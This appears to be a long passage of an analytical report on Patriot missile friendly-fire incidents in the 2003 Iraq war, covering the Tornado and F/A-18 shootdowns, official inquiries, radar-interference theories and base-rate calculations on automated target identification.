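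The battery had reached Kuwait only a month earlier, according to UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004), before its communications suite arrived. The crew could have got information about the Tornado by radio relay through the neighbouring battery, but only if, within about a minute, they asked for it, their neighbours understood which track they meant, and somebody found the answer. A data link would have shown them the wider picture before the emergency began.

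The Cove supports the Board's view that a wider picture would have helped. It adds that the other Tornado of the pair had a working IFF system, and that ZG710 was following the published airspace measures. A crew who knew both facts might have recognised the two aircraft as a returning pair, one of which was not responding to IFF.

The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working throughout the engagement, so it could in principle have received a reply from the other Tornado, and that reply may have appeared on the crew's screen. The Ministry of Defence summary does not state whether the interrogator received one. If it did, the crew had at least one useful clue that they failed to connect with the suspicious track.

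Full communications would have given the crew a reason to doubt the classification. They would still have had to act on that doubt despite a doctrine of trusting the system, so better communications alone might not have prevented the shootdown.

### Mode 1 and the silent transponder

The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, and the Board concluded that this made the accident more likely. It believed that the lack of voice and data links might have made the codes harder for the battery to obtain.

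UPI went further and wrote that the Patriot should have picked up the Tornado's Mode 1 signal, but this is true only if the Tornado was still sending one. The Board thought a power supply failure was the most likely reason the transponder did not respond, and UPI itself reported a complete loss of power. A transponder without power cannot answer in any mode, so the Mode 1 codes would probably have made no difference to ZG710. They would have protected the aircraft if only Mode 4 had failed, which the Board could not entirely rule out.

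The transponder failure is the only factor whose removal the Board said would definitely have prevented the engagement. The fault probably began long before the descent. A British unit equipped with Rapier, a short-range air-defence missile, regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft, and it neither reported the Tornado nor logged a fault. But the Board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any interrogation during the mission. UPI reported that radar units tracking the raid later said the system was not working after take-off. The aircraft may therefore have flown to Baghdad and back without identifying itself and without anyone telling the crew about the fault.

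Investigators reached the power supply explanation mostly by elimination. They ruled out external damage and concluded that Williams had not switched the IFF system off, deliberately or by accident. They also learned that the cockpit might not display certain power failures. The Times reported that a warning light should have come on, but that the power failure had disabled it too. The Board was confident that a fault existed but less sure of its exact nature, and it recommended further research into how the Tornado's IFF system could fail.

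According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*, which examined British inquiries into friendly-fire deaths, the investigation took 12 months, against the ministry's target of 14 weeks. The investigators had to wait for a study of the IFF system by QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, and had difficulty getting American technical data in a format that British systems could use.

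### Routes and instructions

ZG710 followed the published speed and height procedures for returning to Ali Al Salem. The Board found that those procedures did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries or the likely reach of their missiles. A different route might have prevented the shootdown, even within range of the battery. The symbol on the crew's screen showed a missile heading directly at them, and an aircraft passing well to one side would have been less likely to give that impression. The Board said only that the route might have been different, not whether that would have prevented the shootdown.

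Moving the battery would have had a similar effect. At the inquest in October 2006, the coroner, Andrew Walker, criticised the siting of the battery so close to a busy flight path and called the deaths "entirely avoidable" (BBC News, *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'*, 2006). The Board did not describe the accident as a whole as avoidable, but it identified several points at which somebody could have prevented it.

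Procedures existed for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but Main and Williams could have used them only if they had known about the failure. The Board also found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading and listed them as a contributory factor. Its summary does not explain how the wording affected this flight. Clearer instructions would probably not have helped a crew who thought their transponder was working.

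### The British and American accounts

US Central Command, which ran the war, published its conclusions on 14 May 2004, the same day as the ministry. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF transponder. The investigators found that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence, following existing procedures and rules of engagement. They found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

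The two accounts agree that the transponder failed and that the crew obeyed their rules, and the British summary did not accuse the operators of negligence either. They differ over what caused the error. The published American statement gives one technical cause, which was aboard the British aircraft. Five of the British Board's eight factors concern Patriot: its criteria, rules, doctrine and training, the isolation of the battery, and the missing Mode 1 codes.

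Central Command cited the crew's obedience to the rules as part of the reason nobody was at fault. The Board agreed that the crew had complied, but listed the rules among the causes.

This difference may partly reflect what each side chose to publish. Central Command's statement was a short news release, and the US Army had not yet published its own findings. The Army's investigators did criticise Patriot training, so the omission does not show that American officials considered the crew's preparation adequate. The British junior defence minister, Caplin (2004), also shortened the list in his statement to Parliament. He named the IFF failure, the broad criteria and the rules of engagement as contributory factors, but did not mention training, communications or the missing codes.

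The Board had little power to change the American weapon. The ministry published five of the Board's 12 recommendations, and in those five the Board did not ask directly for new Patriot criteria, rules or training. One of the five was to send the full report to the two US investigating boards, and another was for British liaison officers at Central Command to follow up on what the Americans did after issuing their own report.

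## The F-16 and F/A-18 incidents

The day after a Patriot crew shot down the Tornado, a US Air Force F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery in Iraq, mistaking its radar for an enemy one. Nine days later, two Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, near Karbala. Commanders had by then introduced a safeguard against automatic launches, but an order to lift it triggered the launch.

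### The radar lock on the F-16

A Central Command spokesman said the incident happened on Monday 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, though some later accounts give 25 March. The battery's radar locked onto the F-16, and the pilot fired a HARM, an American anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt. An official explained that the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery, according to Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003).

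A fighter's radar warning receiver alerts the pilot when a radar seems to be tracking him. The F-16 pilot's receiver correctly warned him that a ground radar had locked onto him, but he was wrong about whose radar it was. Public accounts do not give the type of radar, if any, that the receiver displayed. It may have misidentified the Patriot, or it may only have reported a lock and left the pilot to guess the source.

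*U.S. F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery in friendly fire incident* (Dewitte, 2003) identified the aircraft as an F-16CJ, a version equipped to attack enemy radars, on its way to a mission near Baghdad. Firing on a warning of radar tracking was accepted practice. *Warning Gear Triggers Missile Strikes* (Kozaryn, 1996) described two F-16 pilots who had fired HARMs in southern Iraq when their instruments indicated that Iraqi radars were tracking them. Pentagon officials said both had acted appropriately, although later analysis did not confirm one of the two indications.

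A lock does not show that the battery had classified the F-16 as hostile. Patriot has to track an aircraft before it can identify it, so crews routinely tracked friendly ones. Press reports disagreed about what the battery was doing:

- Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* described the lock as "preparation for firing a missile". The Washington Post's early version, which *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces -- Again* (2003) relayed, was similar.
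- StrategyPage (2003) claimed that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the system on automatic, and that the software had recognised the F-16 from its IFF signal.

StrategyPage gave no source, and the mortar fire may be a garbled memory of the strike itself. The Register's *Patriot missile* quotes Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who was with the Patriot soldiers, as saying that when the HARM hit, "We all thought we were under Iraqi mortar attack".

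Other aircrews had similar encounters. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* cites the airpower analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that Patriot radars had locked onto "more than a few" allied aircraft. Their crews dropped chaff (metal strips that confuse radar), manoeuvred hard and called the airborne radar planes to get the battery to break its lock. Patriot shot down only two allied aircraft, so a lock was weak evidence that a launch was coming. Some of the calls may have prevented launches, however. Nothing made public shows whether the F-16 pilot tried to call, or what symbol the battery's screen showed for his aircraft.

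### Two batteries and a command centre

Central Command posted a summary of its investigation into White's death on its website on 10 December 2004, more than 20 months after the shootdown. No copy of the summary or the full report has turned up, so the account below rests on press reports that quote the summary, on Riggs's unnamed Army sources and on Hawley's later recollections. A reader of the blog Arms Control Wonk wrote in a note to *Patriot Performance in Iraq* that White's father kept a copy of the accident report online, but it has not turned up either.

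White, who was 30, was flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk with a second F/A-18 just after midnight on 2 April. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home he had named Patriot missiles among his main concerns. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) and NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* together give this sequence from the summary:

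1. A Patriot battery identified White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, the Information and Coordination Central.
2. The centre designated the aircraft's path as a missile track.
3. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and decided that it and the troops it was defending were the target.
4. The centre ordered the second battery to launch status.
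5. Two missiles left the launchers.

White radioed that he had seen the launches, which appeared as two white flashes in his night-vision equipment, and he tried to evade the missiles. Navy officials told his father that the missiles destroyed White's aircraft in less than ten seconds.

Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, identified the second battery as Echo Battery of the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery. Its screens showed a ballistic missile with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's position, and the symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking it. The command centre had the same track, along with another target labelled unknown. Riggs knew the battalion well and had travelled with it until shortly before the shootdown, but his sources were not always accurate. His article says the Tornado appeared as a cruise missile in one passage and as a ballistic missile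 in another, while the British inquiry found that the computer had labelled it an anti-radiation missile.

According to the summary, the separate reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Two reports are stronger evidence than one only if their errors are independent. Both batteries used the same type of radar and the same kind of software in the same crowded airspace, so one cause could have produced errors in both. On the Vincennes, too, people took a second report of an F-14 as confirmation without knowing where it came from.

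### How an order to get ready became a launch

After the Tornado was lost, batteries kept their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Hawley thought commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. On 2 April the tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command centre, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. In Hawley's account, the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

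The three accounts agree on the order but not on what the radar had detected.

| | Central Command's summary, as quoted in the press | Riggs's sources | Hawley |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the track was | White's aircraft, mistaken for a missile | White's aircraft, displayed as a missile | A false track caused by radar interference, with nothing there |
| The order | Second battery to launch status | Echo to bring its launchers up to operate | Launchers to ready |
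| Why missiles launched | Not explained | The order started an automated launch | Automatic mode |
| Why the missiles hit the F/A-18 | It was the target | It was the target | The missile's own seeker found it |

The Washington Post paraphrased the summary as describing an order to launch two missiles, which would make the shot deliberate. The sentence NBC News quoted fits Hawley's version better, because it mentions an order to "launch status" and then the launch. According to the summary's next sentence, the soldiers had violated "proper procedures for obtaining launch status". Central Command did not explain which procedures, so it is unclear whether this refers to the mistake Hawley described or to something else, such as a missing approval.

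The standby order kept the computer from firing the moment the track appeared. This gave people time to look, but readying a launcher was safe only if they had first checked the track or switched to semi-automatic mode. The officer who gave the order was in the battalion's command centre, while the mode was set in the battery's control station. The safeguard therefore depended on one unit remembering another's settings, and it was likely to fail when everyone expected an impact within seconds.

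Little else seems to have changed after the Tornado shootdown. UPI reported that a British commander gave assurances that the rules had been re-evaluated. But Riggs saw no change in the rules of engagement, and wrote that Patriot units were on "weapons free", which he understood to mean that a battalion could launch without asking higher command. In a press report of 7 May 2003, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan Dennis White* (2004), critics asked why the Army had not changed Patriot's programming and firing rules in the ten days between the two shootdowns.

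An Army board of inquiry later recommended a general officer reprimand for the tactical director because it found that he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missiles. Hawley considered this hindsight bias. The missiles' short flight supports him, since the director would have had less than ten seconds to doubt the track, decide and get the order carried out. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, so apparently nobody acted on the recommendation. White's father did not want the soldiers punished.

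### The second F/A-18

Moments after White's aircraft fell, the unknown target began to appear on the screens as a second ballistic missile. According to Riggs, it was the aircraft accompanying White's. Alpha Battery, about 100 miles south of Echo, received orders to launch, but its officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire.

The two batteries saw nearly the same picture, and Riggs attributes the different outcomes to how much time each had. Echo's operators could have opened a page called track amplification data, which would have shown whether the target was flying at a missile's speed or an aircraft's, but Echo fired before anyone could read it. Alpha was farther from the supposed impact point and had time to look.

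The next day Echo's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the battalion and had authority to fire, but its officers held back because they no longer trusted the system. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. Fifteen simultaneous missiles were also harder to believe than one. Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles in the entire three-week advance on Baghdad, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*.

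### False tracks before the shootdown

Patriot crews had seen false missile tracks for weeks. At a command post in Kuwait before the invasion, Riggs watched soldiers studying what looked like an incoming Iraqi missile. An employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Some false tracks were friendly aircraft with the wrong label, and others matched nothing in the sky. The battalion commander demanded an explanation from a Raytheon representative. The company's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them.

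A battery in Jordan had already had the same trouble. An internal Army report quoted by Riggs found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and that doing so could have minimised the problem. Patriot had also targeted friendly aircraft twice in a trial in March 2000 and made simulated engagements of friendly forces in another in April 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

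Echo's crew therefore had reason to be sceptical, and they had learned to distrust tracks that looked wrong. But according to Riggs, this track looked more credible than any false one they had seen. It had a launch point, an impact point and apparent confirmation from other batteries.

### Misread aircraft or ghost

Central Command's summary does not explain why operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile. In May 2003, officials from Central Command and the Army had suggested that aircraft flying in certain ways could look like missiles to Patriot's radar. Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, suspected the software, and said in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that Raytheon had not really understood how it worked. Either idea could explain why a real aircraft was mislabeled, but not the tracks in Kuwait that corresponded to no real object.

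Theodore Postol, the MIT professor who had disputed Patriot's success in 1991, proposed that the radars were interfering with one another. A radar measures distance by timing how long its pulse takes to return. If two similar radars in the same operating mode illuminate one aircraft, the first may also receive the second's pulse slightly later and mistake it for an echo of its own pulse from farther away. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol gives the false target's extra distance as (c × dt + dR) / 2, where c is the speed of light, dt is the time between the two pulses, and dR is the difference in the lengths of their paths.

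Postol's example uses a delay of 0.1 milliseconds. A radio wave covers 30 kilometres in that time, so the radar places the ghost 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. If, for illustration, the aircraft is 20 kilometres away at a height of 10 kilometres, the ghost lies on the same line of sight, 35 kilometres away at a height of 17.5 kilometres. If the delay then shrinks by 10 microseconds every second, the ghost appears to move down that line towards the radar at 1,500 metres a second, about as fast as a short-range ballistic missile. Postol showed that, at certain aircraft heights and distances between radars, a ghost's path could resemble that of an Al-Samoud, one of Iraq's short-range missiles.

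Hawley wrote that the false track on 2 April was later attributed to interference. The 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, which ran Patriot operations in the war, reported that "cluttered cyberspace", with electronic signals disturbing one another, could have contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown. John Pike of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org said the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot batteries so close together.

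Neither source confirms Postol's mechanism, which he called a guess. He had to estimate the batteries' positions from a slide in an Army briefing. His theory also doesn't easily explain the second battery's report. Two radars that each produced a ghost from the same aircraft would usually place the ghosts at different points, so his theory also requires that the system or its operators merged them into a single missile. That is possible, but nobody has shown that it happened.

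If the computer had simply mislabelled White's aircraft, the speed check the crew missed would probably have exposed the error. Under the ghost theory, the track could have shown a missile's speed, and the same check might have made the crew more certain that it was a missile. Alpha's decision to hold fire suggests that careful examination helped with the second aircraft, but the two tracks may not have had the same cause.

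Identification by transponder probably would not have helped either. The May 2003 press report explained that Patriot was not designed to seek an IFF reply from a target it had identified as a missile. (The Tornado's crew did query their track, so this may have applied only to ballistic missiles.)

### The seeker and the Army's reply

Postol also criticized the PAC-3, the new type of Patriot missile that killed White, which switches on its own radar near the target and steers into it. He argued that it should have searched only a small area around the expected missile. Two missiles made large course corrections to reach friendly jets, which he took as proof that something was wrong with their homing. Hawley describes the same event but does not treat it as a fault. The missile searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and found the F/A-18, which was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong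 time".

If the track was a ghost of the kind Postol described, it would have been on the line from the radar through White's aircraft, so a missile fired at it would have flown towards him. Postol's theory of interference therefore weakens his case for a separate homing fault. A seeker that accepts a slow aircraft in place of a ballistic missile still seems dangerous in crowded airspace, although a stricter one might reject some real missiles.

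The Army never publicly answered Postol point by point. In *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), issued on the day Central Command released its findings on White or shortly after, the Army maintained that Patriot had succeeded in its mission, expressed regret for the deaths and referred readers to Central Command for the causes. It also announced software improvements to the "identification, classification and correlation of airborne objects". These changes are consistent with a problem in matching tracks from several radars, though they are not an admission of one. When MIT Technology Review asked about the misidentifications in 2005, the Army and Central Command offered nothing beyond their official reports. A Raytheon spokesman replied that two of the main shortfalls, combat identification and awareness of the wider situation, went beyond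 Patriot.

The Army had been more open internally. The U.S. Army information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (September 2003) acknowledged that problems with training and with connecting systems might have contributed to the friendly-fire incidents. Coyle told Government Executive (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003) that joint tests had found communications problems in identifying friend or foe as far back as the early 1990s.

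### Missing recordings

The Defense Science Board concluded that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes. In White's case, this may be because none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working, according to Riggs, who also reported that soldiers had often complained about breakdowns and a shortage of spares. The Vincennes investigators could compare the crew's memories with the system's recordings, and found that they differed widely. Without recordings from Echo and its battalion, nobody can check the operators' memories of the track in the same way or test Postol's geometry against the radar data.

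Central Command published only a summary. A spokeswoman attributed the long delay to a review of the findings ordered by its commander, General John Abizaid, but she did not know what the review had concluded.

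## Nine enemy missiles among 41,000 friendly flights

Central Command investigated each of the 2003 incidents separately, while the Defense Science Board studied them together and asked how many chances for error the campaign had offered. Michael Wynne, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, commissioned the board's study in June 2003, according to SpaceNews. According to the board's *DSB Newsletter* (2005), a task force was to assess Patriot's performance in Iraq from deployment through use, including logistics, doctrine, training and personnel, and to understand the causes of all the fratricides.

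The task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004. Its chairmen were Michael Williams, a retired Marine general, and William Delaney of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The full report is secret, but the Board put a summary on its website in March 2005. The summary has about three pages of findings, which include no error rates and no reconstruction of either shootdown.

An appendix lists the briefings given to the Defense Science Board task force. An official from the Army office that bought Patriot, who was also the task force's government adviser, gave five of the seven presentations at the first meeting. Later meetings heard from the Army's inspector general, Air Force friendly-fire investigators, Central Command, the Center for Naval Analyses and Raytheon. Although the Army office shaped the early evidence, the task force still criticised the way Patriot worked.

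### The verdict on missile defence

The task force called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was assigned to defend. The task force counted eight of these engagements as successes, based on observations from other sensors, and judged the ninth a probable success. None of the attacking missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The missiles were fairly slow and, unlike Iraq's Scuds in 1991, did not break up in flight. But their short ranges made them harder to intercept, as did commanders' wish to hit them at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads.

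Critics used a different count. Military.com's *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) quotes Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who started from the 23 Iraqi launches in the Army's own history. She subtracted the nine that were intercepted, four that were out of range and one that blew up after launch, leaving nine that Patriot should have intercepted but did not. The Arms Control Association was more cautious. It noted that the Army gave no official reason for not engaging those nine but implied that at least three were heading somewhere harmless.

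Samson's nine probably include cruise missiles, which fly low under power like small aircraft. Patriot shot down none of the cruise missiles. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Chink in the Armor* (2004) summarises an article by the analyst Dennis Gormley, who wrote that low-flying Iraqi cruise missiles and aircraft were hard to tell from friendly helicopters on radar. He also counted ten ballistic missiles that Patriot crews had let fall in the desert or the Gulf. Adding the nine intercepts gives 19, which matches the number of surface-to-surface missile launches listed in a US Air Force compilation, *Operation Iraqi Freedom – By the Numbers* (2003). The task force's verdict therefore seems fair for ballistic missiles, but it is little guide to how Patriot would have coped with a larger cruise missile attack.

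### Three shortfalls

The task force identified three weaknesses behind the fratricides: Mode 4 IFF, information sharing between air-defence systems, and how Patriot was operated.

It was "puzzled" that the Mode 4 deficiency, familiar from exercises, had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon weapons tester, said in a comment quoted by Arms Control Wonk that this was because the Pentagon had never treated IFF as an important purchase in the way it treated large, visible weapons.

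An Army lessons-learned briefing described by Government Executive partly explains why Mode 4 failed so often. In earlier tests and exercises, aircraft transponders had jammed because too many radars were querying them. Crews could still positively identify too small a share of aircraft, and the system had "too many points of failure". The Tornado's transponder fault was therefore one failure in a system that was unreliable throughout the campaign. No public source gives the failure rate.

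The task force wanted the Pentagon to repair Mode 4 and to add protection that did not depend on it, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Army briefing also favoured such procedures. But they were not a simple substitute for Mode 4. The Air Force compilation estimates that controllers were already managing 1,200 airspace measures a day, and the Tornado was following a published route when it was hit.

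The second weakness was that Patriot, Aegis ships and airborne radar planes did not reliably share what they detected. The task force wrote that people tended to assume these systems exchanged data and matched their tracks, when the links and matching methods did not exist. A battery could be "very much alone". The U.S. Army information paper of September 2003 reports that units had failed to receive early warning of ballistic missiles over Link 16, a military data link. It also reports no emphasis on connecting Patriot to the joint network in Kuwait, although Patriot was probably the only system there that would detect a short-range missile.

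A working IFF and a shared air picture can partly replace each other. *Who Goes There*, a 1993 Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, cites a computer simulation of land combat in which fratricide disappeared if forces had either perfect identification equipment or perfect knowledge of where everyone was. Real equipment is never perfect, but the result suggests that a Patriot battery with a poor Mode 4 had a greater need for good communications. Many batteries had both a poor Mode 4 and poor communications.

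The third weakness was what the task force called Patriot's operating philosophy, which relied on automation and on operators who trusted the software. That suited defending against a mass attack, but in Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile engaged. The task force recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. Raytheon's spokesman told SpaceNews that the report had confirmed the system performed as designed. This is compatible with the task force's complaint that the design did not suit this war.

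### Two and a half million chances

The task force reasoned that with 41,000 flights and 60 fire units, or batteries, the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions, so that even very rare failures could kill someone. The multiplication is simple:

41,000 flights × 60 batteries = 2,460,000 possible pairings

If one pairing in a million ended in a mistaken engagement, the campaign would produce two or three of them, and two happened. At that rate, if the errors were independent, the chance of having none would be about 9 percent. Keeping the chance of even one below 10 percent would require an error rate of about one in 23 million.

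The counts of batteries and flights are both rough. The task force counted up to 40 American and 22 coalition batteries, while the U.S. Army later gave 41 and 13. The Air Force compilation gives 41,404 flights over 720 hours, but leaves out special operations flights and Army helicopters. Tankers made about 9,000 of the flights and transports 7,700, and their crews had little reason to fly like a missile. Fighters made about 20,200. More importantly, no aircraft flew past all 60 batteries, which reduces the number of real pairings. However, an aircraft could pass the same battery twice, and a radar that follows it for several minutes has many opportunities to misclassify it.

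This report uses the figure of one in a million because it is round and gives a result close to what happened. It does not measure how well Patriot worked. The calculation does show that a system that almost always leaves friendly aircraft alone could still shoot down two of them. A crew could therefore watch thousands of flights without seeing an error and still be operating a system that was too dangerous for the campaign.

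### How often a missile label was right

An operator who sees a missile symbol needs to know how likely it is that the track is a missile. This differs from the probability that the computer will recognise a missile when one comes. Bayes' rule connects the two. In words, the share of missile labels that are correct equals the number of real missiles labelled as missiles, divided by everything labelled as a missile, including the friendly aircraft labelled by mistake. In symbols:

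P(M | L) = P(L | M) × P(M) / [P(L | M) × P(M) + P(L | F) × P(F)]

M means that a track is a missile, F that it is a friendly aircraft, and L that the computer labels it a missile. P(L | M) is the probability that a real missile gets the label, and P(L | F) is the probability that a friendly aircraft gets it. P(M) and P(F), the base rates, are the shares of missiles and friendly aircraft among all tracks, whatever their label.

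If the computer recognised all nine missiles but mislabelled one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile, it would produce nine correct missile labels and 41 false ones. Only 18 percent of its missile labels would be correct, even though it was right about 99.9 percent of friendly flights. If it mislabelled one friendly flight in 10,000, it would produce about four false labels, and 69 percent of its missile labels would be correct.

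The table extends this to other error rates and to a hypothetical attack with 900 missiles and the same number of friendly flights. All the rates are illustrative, and Patriot's real rates are not public.

| Friendly flights mislabelled | False missile labels | Share of labels correct, 9 missiles | Share of labels correct, 900 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% | 96% |
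| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 69% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 96% | More than 99.9% |

If the computer mislabels one friendly flight in 1,000, an operator who accepts every missile label is right 96 times in 100 in a mass attack (right-hand column). With Iraq's nine missiles in a month (the column beside it), he needs a computer a hundred times more accurate to be right as often. Most missile labels in Iraq are false when the error rate is above about one in 4,600, the ratio of missiles to friendly flights, and this computer's rate is more than four times that.

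This calculation gives each flight one chance of being mislabelled, while the pairings calculation gave it 60, so their error rates cannot be compared directly. It also assumes that errors are independent and that there are no false tracks, meaning tracks with no aircraft behind them. The record contradicts both assumptions. The 15 simultaneous missile tracks on Echo Battery's screens suggest that errors could come in clusters. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) summarises reporting by Riggs of hundreds of false tracks before and during the invasion. With even 200 false tracks and nine real missiles, only about 4 percent of the missile labels would have been correct.

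That estimate depends on one reporter's sources, and some of the ghosts appeared before Iraq had fired anything. But if it is even roughly right, crews rejected the great majority of false tracks, because they fired at only two friendly aircraft. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, of which two, or 18 percent, were fratricides. The match with the 18 percent above is a coincidence, because that figure is the share of labels that are correct in the illustration. In the war, labels led to engagements only after crews had judged them, and sometimes after a delay.

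### What a second source adds

The base rate of nine in 41,000 covers the whole month, so it is the right starting point only for a crew that knows nothing else. A warning from another sensor that Iraq had just launched a missile would make a missile label far more believable, and a radar plane's report of a friendly jet in the same place would make it far less believable. The missing data links mattered because they deprived crews of this kind of information. The Air Force compilation records that space-based sensors detected 26 missile launches, but according to the Army's information paper, some of the early warning did not reach the Patriot units.

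IFF can be added to the calculation too. A missile never answers a query, and a friendly aircraft should. Suppose one flight in 1,000 looks like a missile, and the crew then queries it:

- If transponders fail to answer one time in 100, only one flight in 100,000 both looks like a missile and stays silent. About 96 percent of the remaining labels are correct.
- If they fail one time in five, one flight in 5,000 does so. About eight false labels remain, and 52 percent are correct.

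A missing IFF reply is strong evidence that a track is hostile if the IFF system is reliable and weak evidence if it is not, but the operator sees the same blank response in both cases. The calculation assumes that the two kinds of failure are unrelated and that crews query every suspected missile, although Patriot may not have been designed to query suspected ballistic missiles.

### Missed missiles and false alarms

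A designer can reduce false labels by making the criteria for a missile stricter, but the computer will then also miss some real missiles. Suppose stricter criteria cut the mislabelling rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 and caused the computer to miss one of the nine missiles. Crews would see about 37 fewer false labels over the month, and one missile would get through.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the missile would hit. If an operator counts only deaths, firing makes sense when

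p × D > (1 − p) × A

where p is the probability that the track is a missile, D the number of people the missile would kill, and A the number aboard the aircraft if the track is friendly. For a ballistic missile that would kill 50 people and an aircraft with a crew of two, firing is justified whenever p is above about 4 percent. So even a label that is right only 18 percent of the time could justify a shot, if there were no time to learn more. This is the best argument for Patriot's broad criteria, and crews who had heard repeated warnings of chemical warheads had reason to accept it.

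The argument is much weaker for anti-radiation missiles. Such a missile would have threatened the radar and the few soldiers near it. If it would have killed three, firing on a possible Tornado would be justified only if the probability that it was a missile exceeded 40 percent. Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems, so every such label was false, however accurate the computer was. The crew could not know that, and losing the radar would have exposed the troops it protected to ballistic missiles. Still, the small number of people at risk was a reason to require stronger evidence for this label than for a ballistic missile label.

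The Office of Technology Assessment describes the same trade-off for whole armies. As measures against friendly fire become stricter, losses to friendly fire fall and losses to the enemy rise, so total losses first fall and then rise. In its example from the 1991 Gulf War, some people alleged that strict IFF requirements had let an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down a US Navy jet. The Pentagon thought a surface-to-air missile had probably hit the jet, so the case is doubtful. The office also notes that coalition forces shot down none of their own aircraft in that war, because they won control of the air so quickly that they could accept very restrictive rules.

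Few of the warnings in 1991 had been real. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* found at least 60 logged false alarms of missile attack in the Kuwait theatre, not counting the times when Patriots fired at false targets. Its investigators thought these alarms may have made attacks seem more frequent than they were. An operator who estimates the number of missiles from the number of alarms will overestimate the base rate and trust the next alarm too much.

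Giving operators more control can work better than a choice between two settings, because a person can wait a few seconds or ask another unit. Coyle told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more say without adding much time. In the same article, Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, worried that major changes might slow future operations. The time available depends on the weapon. The Arms Control Association reports that crews had about 90 seconds to detect and engage a FROG-7, a short-range Iraqi rocket.

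The base rate can also change faster than software or training. The task force expected future wars to be harder than Iraq, with missiles and aircraft attacking together. TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1400 Iranian Missiles and Drones in Epic Fury* reports that the Army command that ran Patriot in 2003 engaged 125 ballistic missiles in the 12-day war between Iran and Israel, and over 1,200 missiles and drones in the later Operation Epic Fury. If there were 1,200 real threats among 41,000 friendly flights, and a computer mislabelled one friendly flight in 1,000, about 97 percent of the flights it labelled as threats would be real ones. But many of the threats in Epic Fury were drones, which fly more like aircraft than ballistic missiles do, so the error rate would probably not stay at one in 1,000.

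## Why operators accepted a wrong identification

There were nine enemy missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, so a missile label on a Patriot screen could easily be wrong. Crews acted on it anyway, much as the officers of the Vincennes acted on a report that an F-14 was diving at them. The false identifications over Iraq came from the Patriot computer, whereas the Vincennes's computer held correct measurements and crew members passed on false reports.

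### Trust in colleagues and trust in software

In the US Department of Defense report, Fogarty judged that Captain Rogers "might not have engaged" the airliner if the ship's computer had been his only source of information. The computer's measurements showed the airliner climbing steadily and sending only a civilian Mode 3 reply, which contradicted what people were telling him.

However, an operator had entered the F-14 label into the same computer as the measurements, so a captain who relied only on the displays would still have seen a climbing aircraft tagged as a fighter. Crowe thought Rogers would have had to treat even an untagged aircraft as hostile. The evidence therefore supports little more than Fogarty's "might".

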